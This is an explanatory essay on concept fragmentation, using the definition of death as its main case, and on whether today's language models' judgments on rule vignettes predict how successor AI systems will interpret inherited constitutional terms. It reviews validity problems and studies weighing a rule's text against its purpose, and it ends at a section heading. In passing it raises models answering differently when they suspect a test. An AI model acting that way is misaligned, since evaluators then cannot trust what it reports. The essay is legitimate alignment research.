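# Can the way today's language models interpret concepts predict how their successors will?

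## What is concept fragmentation, and why might a successor AI face it?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce text. A prompt is the text someone gives it to respond to. To find out how a model understands a word or a rule, researchers often put a vignette, which is a short written case, in the prompt and ask for a judgment, such as whether a rule against lying covers a misleading silence. A term's extension is the set of cases it applies to, and to extend a concept is to decide whether it applies to a new kind of case.

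Concept fragmentation is the discovery that a term people treated as naming one thing covers several distinct things, so that old uses no longer settle new ones. Humans have made this discovery many times, often in science and medicine. Today's models readily answer vignettes, but the systems whose answers matter more may not exist yet. They will probably be far more capable, earlier models will have helped train them, and their rules will contain words like "harm", "consent" and "person" that humans wrote down for their predecessors. Such a system may find that one of these words has fragmented, and that past usage doesn't settle which of its meanings the rule was about.

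### How one concept becomes several

Philosophers of science say a concept has fragmented when a term widely assumed to have a single meaning turns out to have several, none with a better claim to the word than the others, and people then adopt different definitions for different theoretical uses. Some biologists, for example, group organisms into species by common descent, and others by whether they interbreed and leave fertile offspring, a test that doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually. Chemists have at least three concepts of an acid, and materials scientists who call one sample harder than another may mean that it better resists scratching, denting, or breaking. Ordinary homonyms like "bank" don't count, because nobody ever thought that river banks and savings banks were the same kind of thing.

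Concepts usually start to fragment when someone asks for a definition. Somebody proposes one, somebody else finds a counterexample (the Pope is an unmarried man, yet few people would call him a bachelor), and the proposals pile up. The concept fragments only when people stop asking which definition is correct, start keeping the useful ones, and notice that they have kept more than one. "Boiled egg" hasn't fragmented because nobody has built a theory on it. But a field coins its terms when it knows only a small fraction of the phenomena it will eventually have to explain. When people find new phenomena that are close to the old ones but different, they extend the old term to cover them because it was useful before, and they end up using one term for several purposes.

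Some philosophers conclude that scientists should expect most of their concepts to fragment sooner or later. They rely partly on a list of twenty concepts that have fragmented or plausibly might, which is weak evidence because the examples were chosen to illustrate the trend. The account of when concepts fragment is stronger support, and it seems to apply to value terms too. Many decisions depend on a word like "harm" in a rule, and the number of unforeseen cases keeps growing.

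Once a concept has fragmented, people can keep the term despite its several meanings, split it into narrower terms ("biospecies", "phylospecies"), or drop it, either entirely or only in some debates. The case for dropping it is stronger when the term already has many different uses or when the conclusion at hand depends heavily on it. For example, two people arguing over whether chess is a sport probably disagree about whether a sport requires physical skill, and they can argue about that instead. Defining the old term and continuing to use it works less well than it should. The philosopher Mathias Frisch explained what he meant by "theory" in a book arguing that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, but still ended up in a largely verbal dispute with critics who had a slightly different idea of the theory.

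This advice works for people who are free to rephrase their questions, but less well for people bound by a rule. If the law forbids a surgeon to cause a death, dropping the word "death" changes the rule, and somebody has to decide what replaces the word.

### One word, several ways to be dead

For most of history the word "death" needed no such decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* (revised by Adam Omelianchuk and David DeGrazia in July 2026), people looked for unresponsiveness, breathlessness and the absence of a pulse over some minutes. This worked because none of these functions could outlast the others for long. If the brain was destroyed, breathing stopped and then the heart did, and if the heart stopped, the brain was soon destroyed. In the 1950s, mechanical ventilation made it possible for a patient to lose all brain function and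 still have a beating heart. Surgeons could soon use that heart for a transplant, but taking it, or switching off the ventilator, risked breaking homicide law. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed irreversible coma, which doctors now call brain death, as a new criterion for death. At least 83 countries have protocols for diagnosing it, according to *Death pluralism* (Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias, 2023).

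The old signs no longer occurred together, so anyone who wanted to keep using the word had to respond somehow. There are roughly six ways to do so, and each has had defenders.

Most participants in the debate want to keep one part of the old concept of death and drop the rest, but they disagree about which part. Some keep the circulation of blood. Others keep the functioning of the whole brain, arguing that a patient without it resembles a decapitated body on life support and that the brain makes a collection of organs into a single organism. Alan Shewmon, the best-known critic of that view, pointed to bodies that met the whole-brain criteria but still healed wounds, fought infections and, in a few instances, carried a fetus. British doctors look for the permanent loss of consciousness and of the drive to breathe, both of which depend on the brainstem. Many philosophers would keep only the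 capacity for consciousness, but no country has made that standard law and no validated test for it exists.

A more cautious lawmaker could require circulation, breathing and brain function all to have ceased, beyond the possibility of resuscitation, as James Bopp proposed to a US drafting committee in 2022. Nobody with a claim to be alive would then count as dead. But wherever the law also requires organ donors to be dead first, this rule would exclude brain-dead donors. In Spain, Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues report, these donors supply the organs for more than 65% of transplants.

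The *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, a model statute for American states, counts a person as dead after the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". In many patients diagnosed with brain death, the brain still controls the release of vasopressin, a hormone that keeps the body's internal state steady. The standard examination does not test for this, so doctors declare these patients dead. Some critics think the doctors are breaking the statute, because its brain criterion covers "all functions".

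Halevy and Brody argued in 1993 that the line between life and death should depend on the purpose for drawing it. In their view, some patients are neither fully alive nor fully dead, and organ donation, life insurance and the withdrawal of futile treatment could each use a different line. Opponents doubt that anyone could get used to hearing that a relative is partly dead.

Another option is to stop using the term in decisions that used to depend on it. For example, a law could let surgeons take organs from anyone who consented in advance and whom the operation can no longer harm, without settling whether the donor is dead.

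Finally, the law can let people choose which standard of death applies. New Jersey lets people record an objection to neurological criteria. Japan uses the circulatory standard by default and lets people opt in to the neurological one to donate organs. Such arrangements respect disagreement, which is common. In an Australian survey that Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues cite, 29.8% of respondents either did not consider a brain-dead patient dead or were unsure. But these arrangements also make the outcome depend on who chooses. Critics point out that whether a crime is murder or aggravated assault could depend on what the victim's family believes about brain death.

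Three patients are enough to show how far the verdicts diverge.

| Resolution | On a ventilator, no brain function left | On a ventilator, brain still regulates one hormone | Breathes unaided, will never regain consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep circulation | alive | alive | alive |
| Keep the whole brain | dead | alive, if "all functions" means all | alive |
| Keep the brainstem | dead | dead | alive |
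| Keep consciousness | dead | dead | dead |
| Require all | alive | alive | alive |
| Accept any | dead | alive, if "all functions" means all | alive |
| Vary by purpose | dead for organ donation, perhaps not for life insurance | dead for organ donation, perhaps not for life insurance | not dead for organ donation |
| Drop the term | no verdict; each decision needs its own test | no verdict | no verdict |
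| Ask someone (New Jersey) | dead, unless the record holds an objection | as under "accept any", unless the record holds an objection | alive |

Real patients have met one criterion for death but not another. Doctors in California declared Jahi McMath dead on neurological grounds in 2013, and she was declared dead again in 2018, on circulatory grounds and under New Jersey law.

More medical knowledge would not have settled which concept of death to use. Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues know of nobody who denies that brain-dead patients can go on producing hormones. People disagree about whether this counts as a function and whether it matters. Using the term "biologically dead" does not help much either, because the concepts it depends on also fragment. Biologists work with several concepts of an organism, and *How many ways can you die?* argues that these give different results for brain-dead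 patients. "Irreversible" also has more than one sense. If doctors could restart a heart with a bypass machine but will not because the patient refused resuscitation, the heart has stopped irreversibly only in the weaker sense that it will not beat again. Programmes that take organs after the heart stops usually wait five minutes and rely on this weaker sense.

Nowak (2025) concludes in *When does life end?* that people choose among such concepts of death according to the interests they want to protect, for instance those of patients waiting for an organ or of religious communities that hold all biological life sacred. This seems right, and if it is, a system that knew all of physiology would still have to choose. Nowak proposes defining death as the permanent inability to have interests, but that looks like another way of keeping only one part of the original concept, and someone who holds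 all biological life sacred has no reason to accept it.

### The same problem in artificial agents

Writers on AI also encountered this difficulty when they asked what happens to a machine's goals when its model of what the world contains changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines an agentic system as one that can operate independently in pursuit of a goal. A language model becomes an agent when it acts over many steps through tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the scaffold.

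An agent's world model, or ontology, consists of the kinds of things and relations it uses to represent the world. *Math for AI safety* writes the world model as a pair (*p*, *T*), where *p* is a probability distribution that links states of the world to the observations they produce, and *T* is the agent's account of how its actions change the state. When the world does not behave as the pair predicts, a good agent will want a better pair, and a goal that its designers wrote in terms of the old states may not carry over to the new one.

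The term "ontological crisis" for this predicament comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and need not appear at all. Its goal may now have no definite meaning, and it cannot plan until it has translated the goal into the terms of the new physics. De Blanc proposed a mathematical procedure for translating between small models, but called it ad hoc and recommended finding out how humans reinterpret their values when their own understanding of the world changes in this way.

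Stuart Armstrong calls a wider family of such failures "model splintering". A model splinters when conditions change so much that once-valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an imagined police AI that has learned to equate death with a stopped heart and so arrests heart transplant surgeons. They say this can happen to every concept outside mathematics, because human concepts pick out collections of features that have so far gone together. Concept extrapolation repairs a splintered concept by extending it to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a value or a goal, they call the repair value extrapolation.

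Franklin and colleagues make the repair of "death" look tidier than it was. They write as though people had updated the definition to brain death and moved on, but the parties to that debate disagree about which part of the old meaning most needs preserving. Armstrong is more careful in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, where he describes splintering as a continuum. At one end, someone wonders whether a car in a new colour is still a car, and it clearly is. At the other end, the whole ontology changes and it may be quite unclear what to do. Some old concepts have one real heir, and others have several. Temperature, for example, survives in physics as a relation between energy and entropy, and also in the study of how a hot day feels. Concept fragmentation is the case with several heirs, so it covers only part of what Armstrong means by splintering.

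Armstrong thinks people can extend value concepts well. His example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, though he grants that this result seems to contradict what the writers intended. The example is encouraging to anyone who already approves of the result, but it is less useful as a method for extending concepts, because someone who had only the sentence and the writers' intentions could have defended other extensions.

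### Why anyone would want to know in advance

A successor is a later AI system that takes over an earlier one's role and is meant to inherit its values. It is self-trained if its training data, grading or design came largely from earlier models. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong treats a gain in capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in a system's world model. If so, a much more capable successor should encounter fragmented concepts more often than its predecessors did. It will draw distinctions that they could not. It will also be able to do new things, some of which will separate features that used to occur together, as ventilators did.

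Some developers already write down the values and rules they train a model to follow in a document they call a constitution, as Anthropic does for its Claude models. Such a document has to use ordinary value terms, because no others are available, and a successor would inherit those terms. A constitution might, for example, forbid a system to help cause a death, and a successor trained on it might manage a hospital's transplant list. The rule's wording doesn't determine which resolution the successor should use. For the patient in the first column of the table, who has no brain function but a beating heart, the rule would block the operation under some resolutions, permit it under others, and require the system to ask under the last.

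If developers knew how a successor would interpret a concept, they could act before it was in wide use, when changes are easier to make. They could add the missing distinction to the document, change the training, or decide that questions about certain terms must always go back to a human. The same knowledge is less useful later, because a widely used system may apply its interpretation in many places before anyone notices that there was a choice to make. If that system helps to train the next one, it may also pass the interpretation on. Bioethicists have argued about brain death for more than fifty years, and families, courts and religious authorities have had time to object. An AI that settles such a question in the middle of a task leaves no time for objections.

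However, the successor does not exist yet, so researchers can only present vignettes to today's models, some of which may help train the successor.

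## What must hold for a model's answers today to predict its successors?

Suppose a researcher gives a current model the rule against helping to cause a death and describes a patient with a beating heart but no brain function. The model answers that a surgeon may take the heart. The researcher wants to conclude that a successor managing a transplant list will interpret the rule the same way. At least five things must be true for that conclusion to hold.

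1. The answer reflects a stable tendency. If the researcher rewords the vignette without changing the facts, the model still permits the operation.
2. The tendency is more than recognition of a known experiment. Bioethicists have written a great deal about such patients, and a model trained on that writing might repeat the usual verdict, or answer differently because it suspects a test.
3. The model acts on the tendency. As an agent with access to hospital records, it would schedule the operation that it approved of on paper.
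4. The tendency carries over from ordinary borderline cases to fragmented concepts. Whether a misleading silence is a lie is a hard question about a concept that otherwise works well. A successor may have to apply a concept that has come apart.
5. The tendency persists through self-training and through scaling, which means training with more data and computing power.

A failure at any one of these links can spoil the prediction. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurements. In their example, if a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it is reasonable to infer that it can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much less reasonable to infer that it reasons like a human expert. Predicting a model's answer to one vignette from its answer to a similar one resembles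 the linear algebra inference. Predicting a successor's conduct goes further than either of their inferences, because the system changes as well as the task.

A model's answer is some evidence about how it reads a rule, though it is hard to say how much. Some critics of AI testing hold that behaviour is no evidence of an underlying ability unless some theory gives a reason to expect that ability in the system. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, puts this rule into probabilities and derives the absurd result that a system's failure at a task would count as evidence that it has the very feature the theory requires. Rushing is writing about abilities such as deception, but the argument seems to apply to interpretive tendencies as well.

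### How a successor at work differs from a model in a study

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds beyond the conditions studied. It always concerns a particular target, since no experiment's results hold everywhere. Social scientists divide it into four dimensions: subjects, treatments (whatever the experimenter varies), outcomes and contexts. A successor model doing real work differs on all four from a current model in a vignette study.

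| Dimension | Vignette study today | Successor at work |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | a handful of existing models | one system, more capable and partly trained by earlier models |
| Treatments | a short case that states the relevant facts and changes one of them | a long task, with the facts scattered through records and messages |
| Outcomes | a verdict or a rating | an action, such as moving a patient up a list |
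| Contexts | today's medicine, law and oversight, with nothing at stake in the answer | the medicine, law and oversight of the time, with a patient's life at stake |

Differences between subjects are the easiest to handle if the study includes enough variety. If capable models give more weight to a rule's purpose than weak ones do, and the study includes both, a researcher can reweight the results toward the capable ones. Reweighting cannot help with a feature that did not vary in the study. Political scientists who test a get-out-the-vote campaign only in safe districts have no data on its effect in competitive ones, however many voters they recruit. Likewise, a study with no self-trained models has no data on how such models interpret concepts.

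A treatment often changes more than the one thing it is meant to change. In a laboratory experiment in Zimbabwe in 2015, a researcher induced fear by asking opposition supporters to describe something that made them afraid, a method that tends to stir up several negative emotions together. Similarly, a sentence in a vignette saying that a patient's brain still regulates one hormone changes a medical fact, but it may also cue the model that the question is about the philosophy of death. Outcomes can also be hard to measure. The researcher in Zimbabwe could not ethically measure whether people went to opposition meetings, so she recorded whether they would wear a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan and how they answered hypothetical questions. Wearing a wristband is at least an act, whereas most vignette studies have only the hypothetical questions.

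Once a study is over, statistical corrections can do little about differences between its treatments and outcomes and those of its target. Researchers have to design the study to resemble the target from the start, for example by giving the model tools and a simulated hospital to run.

### Direction, size and single verdicts

A study can support some predictions more easily than others. Suppose a sentence about a rule's purpose makes current models more willing to permit the operation. A researcher could predict the direction of this effect in a successor, its size in percentage points, or the successor's verdict on one patient.

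To predict the size of the effect, the researcher must either match the target closely or correct for every relevant difference. To predict only its direction, it is enough that the effect was positive in every variation the researcher tried and that the successor's effect lies between the smallest and largest of these. Assuming that a successor will fall within this range is risky. Suppose the sentence adds 30 points in a weak model, 15 in a stronger one and 5 in the strongest. The effect is positive in all three, but the successor will be stronger still, and if the trend continues, its effect will be below 5 points and could be zero or negative.

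Predicting a successor's verdict takes more than predicting which way a sentence will shift it. If the sentence raises a successor's chance of permitting the operation from 20% to 35%, the researcher predicted the direction correctly, but the successor will still probably say no. Developers drafting a constitution could use the direction to anticipate which way successors are likely to stretch their wording, but the hospital needs to know whether the successor will permit the operation.

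### The extrapolator's circle

Any of these predictions requires some reason to think that today's model and its successor are alike in the respects that matter. Such a reason seems hard to find. People study a stand-in because they cannot study the target well enough directly, but to show that the stand-in is suitable, they seem to need the same knowledge of the target that they hoped to get from the stand-in. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle, and Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's account with language models in mind.

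One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this oddly makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows.

Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms at a few well-chosen points. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes it too, and a trial would have been unethical. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively but rats and humans did not, which made the rat the better model for humans. The researchers didn't have to trace the whole process in people. They only had to compare the stages where the species were likely to differ, especially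 a late stage that any effect of the poison must pass through before it causes cancer.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this escape works much less well for predictions. By the time anyone compared the species, people had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, and the open question was whether the aflatoxins had caused the cancer. Someone planning a policy usually has to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Existing data from the new region can't show what people there would do with free nets, because nobody has ever handed them out there. The charity could hand out nets and see what happens, but then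 it would no longer need the first region's results.

Khosrowi suggests partial remedies. The charity could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, or ask residents what they would do with a net, though people misjudge and misreport their own future behaviour. Both remedies require a region that already exists, so researchers can't apply their equivalents to a successor that nobody has trained yet. They could ask a current model what its successor would do, but that is more like asking residents of the first region what people in the second would do.

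Steel's solution is therefore mostly unavailable until training begins, with two partial exceptions. Developers will build the target themselves, so they can know some of its parts in advance, such as the wording of its constitution, and can choose to keep others the same. They can also test a past transition, treating an old model as the stand-in and the model that replaced it as the target. This shows whether a tendency survived that transition, but not whether the next one will be of the same kind. Steel's discussion of interventions that change the system they act on gives a reason for doubt. Trott repeats Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice harvests a year. At first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners found that they had to harvest quickly and rented machines, so they stopped offering the feasts and bonuses they had once used to secure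 labourers. A correct account of the village before the project would have been a poor guide to the village afterwards. Self-training could be an intervention of this kind, because it changes the process that produces the tendencies.

A target that lies in the future poses its own problem. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls external validity for such targets "temporal validity" and argues that knowledge decays when the things it describes change quickly. Munger later reached a starker conclusion, which Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, set out as a contradiction: external validity requires knowledge of the target, the target is in the future, and nobody can have knowledge of the future. Jang and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. People know what a light switch will do tomorrow because they understand the mechanism and have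 good reason to expect it to stay the same. When findings about people or companies go out of date, it is often because those people or companies have adapted, and researchers can study how they adapt.

The reply seems right, but it is only slightly reassuring here. One of their own examples is companies tuning AI models to do well on publicised benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A developer who read that its models misinterpret "consent" would presumably train the next one differently, and the researchers' prediction would fail because the developer had acted on it.

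### What small experiments give up

Machine learning researchers face a milder form of the same problem. Training a leading model costs so much that nobody can train it repeatedly to see what each change does, so they experiment on cheaper substitutes, or proxies. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat this work as causal inference. They write ψ for the training recipe, meaning everything about a model's training that developers control, *a* for a change to it, and *y* for an outcome such as a test score. The effect of the change is

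τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ],

which is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. An experiment on a small model with recipe ψ′ measures τ(*a*, *y*; ψ′), and it answers the original question only if the two effects are equal.

In small experiments, a researcher can train many small models, so that chance differences average out (statistical validity), and control which ones get the change being tested, so that the difference can be attributed to that change (internal validity). König and colleagues argue that using a proxy to get these benefits always weakens another kind of validity. Using a smaller model weakens external validity, because the effect may differ at full scale. Using a substitute treatment or outcome weakens construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. For example, privacy researchers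 often estimate how much a model memorises in its original training by training a finished model further on the same few texts several times. Repetition makes memorising more likely, so their estimates tend to be too high.

König and colleagues wrote their framework for changes to training, so it applies only by analogy to a vignette study, which changes just the prompt. A vignette study that aims to predict a successor uses substitutes for the model, the treatment and the outcome, and each substitute adds a way for the prediction to fail.

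Small models have a mixed record of predicting how larger ones behave. In one case that König and colleagues cite, developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But several groups found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same, and self-training changes the mix. Most of the successes also concern how well a model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size. Some behaviours appear only above a certain size, so researchers can't study them in smaller models. Detecting that a concept such as "death" has fragmented may be one of these behaviours, in which case small models can't show what a larger model does after detecting it. Researchers also have to train the large model to find out whether results from small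 models hold at full scale.

### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how quickly a chain of fairly strong links weakens. Suppose researchers score many models on how far they favour a rule's purpose over its text, and do so in five ways: from answers to one wording, from answers to many wordings, from answers given with no sign of a test, from actions on ordinary borderline cases, and from actions on fragmented concepts. Suppose the correlations between neighbouring scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation at all. In a simple linear chain, each score depends on the one before it and otherwise on chance, and the correlations multiply:

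0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30.

The first score accounts for about 9% of the variance in the last, which is the square of their correlation. Using the first score to predict the last would give a typical error only about 5% smaller than guessing the average every time. Predicting whether the last score will be above or below average works slightly better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a model above average on the first score has about a 60% chance of being above average on the last, compared with 50% by chance. These figures leave out scaling and self-training. If they added a link of 0.5, the correlation would fall to about 0.15 and the share of variance to 2%.

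The calculation underestimates the correlation between the first and last scores if the links share a cause. If a single influence, such as a constitution that a developer uses for every release, accounts for all the correlations among the scores, the same four figures imply a correlation of between 0.62 and 0.76. This is because the influence affects the last score directly, not through the scores in between. Shared causes are common in language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract abilities from benchmark scores, the result is often little more than a measure of the model's size. A score for "favours purpose over text" might also turn out to be a measure of size. And a shared cause helps with prediction only as long as developers leave it in place.

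Correlations can also understate what people know, because they describe only the differences between models. Practically every model, old or new, will classify a sleeping patient as alive, so people can predict that a successor will do the same without using a correlation.

The calculation overestimates how well today's answers predict a successor's if the links are weaker for successors than for the models in the study, which is likely when a successor is more capable than any of those models. It also gives too high an estimate if researchers measure each link on a different set of models and multiply the results as though they came from the same set. The links may also be nonlinear. For example, a tendency might grow with capability up to some point and then reverse. If any link is zero, the product is zero, however strong the others are.

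## How do current models apply rules to cases the rules did not foresee?

To predict what a successor would do with an inherited rule, it helps to know what current models do with an ordinary one. Irish law requires some applicants for citizenship to show a year of "continuous residence". In 2019 the Irish High Court ruled against Roderick Jones, an Australian applicant, because it took "continuous" to mean unbroken, so that even a day trip abroad would disqualify an applicant. The Court of Appeal found this too literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel. The High Court relied on the rule's literal text, while the Court of Appeal gave more weight to its purpose, meaning what its makers wanted to achieve.

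### Crossing a rule's text with its purpose

A rule's text and purpose usually agree, so most cases can't show which of them a reader relies on. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), wrote vignettes in which the two can conflict. In one, a restaurant owner posts the rule "No Dogs Permitted" to prevent interruptions by unruly pets. Joe brings an unruly dog, which violates both the text and the purpose. Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog, which violates only the text. Bill brings a naughty pet monkey, which violates only the purpose. Steve and some colleagues come to dinner without any animals, which violates neither.

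In one experiment, some participants had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait fifteen seconds and explain their answers in writing. The table gives the share who said the rule had been broken, averaged over several rules with the same structure.

| Case | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? | Said "broken" after a delay | Said "broken" under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
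| Unruly dog | yes | yes | 96% | 94% |
| Guide dog | yes | no | 67% | 52% |
| Pet monkey | no | yes | 26% | 43% |
| No animals | no | no | 6% | 7% |

The effect of text is the average gap between cases that break the rule's text and cases that don't. After a delay, it was (96 + 67 − 26 − 6) / 2, or about 66 percentage points. The effect of purpose, calculated the same way, was about 24 points. Under time pressure, the effect of text was 48 points and the effect of purpose was 39, so people relied more on the text when they had time to reflect.

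People seem to depart from a rule's text largely when they disapprove of what someone did, and much less out of loyalty to the rule's makers. In another experiment, a family adopts the rule "Do not touch anyone outside the home", either to avoid a dangerous virus or to preserve its racial purity. When a rule had a decent purpose, participants' agreement that someone had broken it rose by about 2 points on a seven-point scale if the action defeated that purpose. When the purpose was immoral, the increase was 0.35 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

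### Old vignettes and new ones

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested thirteen language models with the same design in five experiments. Earlier work had found that models' answers to such vignettes closely match people's, but the vignettes had been online before the models' training ended, so the models might have memorised the published results.

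For their first experiment, Study 1A, they wrote a second set of vignettes to match the first. The four rules covered dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. In the new restaurant vignettes, the notice reads "Dogs are forbidden", a disabled man brings a service dog, and a squawking parrot replaces the monkey. By January 2025 they had collected answers from 115 people and from 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. None of these models had training data from later than May 2024. Each person or run rated all sixteen cases from either the old set or the new one, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the person broke the rule) to 7 (strongly agree).

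Both text and purpose affected the ratings of people and of all four models, in the new vignettes as well as the old. Nunes and colleagues had predicted that the two sets would produce the same results, but people gave the text slightly less weight in the new one, where its effect was 2.78 points instead of 3.08. The text effect also fell in all four models, from a range of 3.08 to 4.2 points in the old vignettes to 2.62 to 3.54 in the new ones, and their purpose effects grew.

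This is good evidence against rote memorisation, because nobody had published answers to the new vignettes and the models could hardly have copied a difference that the experimenters had not noticed. However, the human shift accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's ratings and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.036). It could be a fluke, in which case the models were not tracking anything in human judgment. The new vignettes are also similar to the old ones. A model that had learned from published studies how people treat guide dogs and monkeys would need to generalise only slightly to handle service dogs and parrots.

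Study 1B used newer and mostly smaller models: Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. By then the second set of vignettes was also online, so the study tested robustness but could not guarantee that the vignettes were new to the models. Nunes and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Two versions told the model only that it was taking part in a study, and two longer ones added instructions such as how to format the answer. They also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". A model that answered 6 or 7 to every vignette with a forbidden dog, regardless of what the numbers meant, would then have given the opposite verdict.

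These changes altered the sizes of the effects but never removed them. Across conditions, the text effect ranged from 1.75 to 2.72 points and the purpose effect from 0.8 to 1.19. The models' average ratings also correlated strongly with people's. The median correlation was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775, for GPT-5 Mini. Correlations were higher for the new vignettes than for the old ones, whereas memorisation of the published results would produce the opposite pattern.

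Correlations of this size are less impressive than they look, because half of the cases are easy. A program that answered "broken" whenever someone broke the text, regardless of purpose, would correlate at about 0.93 with the four "after a delay" averages in the table above. Yet it would always answer that Derek had broken the rule and that Bill had not. The separate estimates for text and purpose are better evidence, because such a program would show a purpose effect of zero.

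### Instructions that should not matter

Time pressure changes people's judgments because it gives them less time to think. In Studies 2A and 2B, Nunes and colleagues added a reminder after each vignette, either that there were only four seconds to answer or that the model must reflect for fifteen seconds first. The models had to answer with a single digit, so they did the same amount of computation whichever reminder they received. A model that had memorised the human results should still reproduce them, giving more weight to the rule's text after the "delay", while a model that had learned to apply rules should ignore the reminder.

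In Study 2A, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 responded the same way whether they were told to hurry or to wait. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified cases like the guide dog's as violations 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to wait. That change was about as large as the human one, but the instruction made no difference to how it classified cases like the monkey's. Claude 3 Opus's rate rose from 89% to 98% on the guide-dog cases, as people's does. Its rate also rose on the monkey cases, from 18% to 24%, whereas people become less likely to see a violation there when they have longer to think.

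All four newer models in Study 2B responded to the reminder. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people. Unlike people, Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave purpose more weight after the "delay". These effects were less consistent than the effects of text and purpose, which held under every system prompt and both scales. Qwen 3, for example, responded significantly to the reminder in only two of the six subsets of the data.

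Nunes and colleagues conclude that the results on the whole speak against memorisation, though they concede that it looks more likely in the smaller models. This reading is a little generous, because they would count only a model that matches people on both kinds of case as evidence of memorisation. They treat a model that ignores the reminder as competent, and one that responds in a non-human way as at least not copying. Only two of the eight models met their standard for competence, which is to ignore mentions of time. The experiments do show that most of these models were not repeating the published results, but also that an irrelevant sentence can move a model's verdict on a hard case by sixteen points.

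Study 3 varied the amount of computation directly. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many let the user set how much effort they spend. Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high effort, sixty times each, using prompts that did not mention time. Effort had no detectable effect on three of the models. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high, by an amount that depended on the type of case. In Claude Sonnet 5, the text effect fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, where 1 would mean that breaking the text always changed the answer. Nunes and colleagues describe both changes as shifts toward the rule's purpose. If so, extra reasoning moved these two models in the opposite direction from people, who rely more on the text when they have time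 to reflect.

### The case for a general competence

Nunes and colleagues argue from these results that the models have a general competence in applying rules. In their view, a competent reader responds only to differences that matter, even in unfamiliar cases. The models responded to text and purpose in new vignettes, under different instructions and with the scale reversed. Most did so without extended reasoning, much as a fluent speaker uses a word without working out its definition. A model can be competent without agreeing with people in everything. It need not, for example, show the effects of a time limit that doesn't apply to it.

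For predicting a successor, whether this tendency is general matters more than whether it counts as competence. It was general in the sense that text and purpose affected all thirteen models in the expected directions. But the experiments involve a small number of everyday rules, and hardly anyone would object to the purposes in the old and new vignettes. The results therefore don't show whether models follow a rule's purpose whether or not they approve of it or, like people, follow it mainly when they approve. Both tendencies lead to the same verdict on the monkey, but they would lead to different verdicts on the family that forbids touching to preserve its racial purity, and perhaps also when a successor disagrees with its constitution's aims.

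The models' answers also varied less than people's did. Nunes and colleagues tried to correct for this through temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable words. They tested ten temperatures for each model in Study 1A and kept the one whose spread of answers came closest to the human spread. Even so, the standard deviation of answers to the same vignette averaged 1.16 points among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 among the models, and some models gave exactly the same answer to some vignettes every time. (For Gemini and Llama the gap was too small to be statistically significant in this study.)

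This makes some sense, because 240 runs of one model are more like one person answering 240 times than like 240 people answering once. Low variance makes it easier to predict what that model will say when asked again, but not what the next model will say, because repeated runs still sample only one model.

### Where models disagree about a constitution

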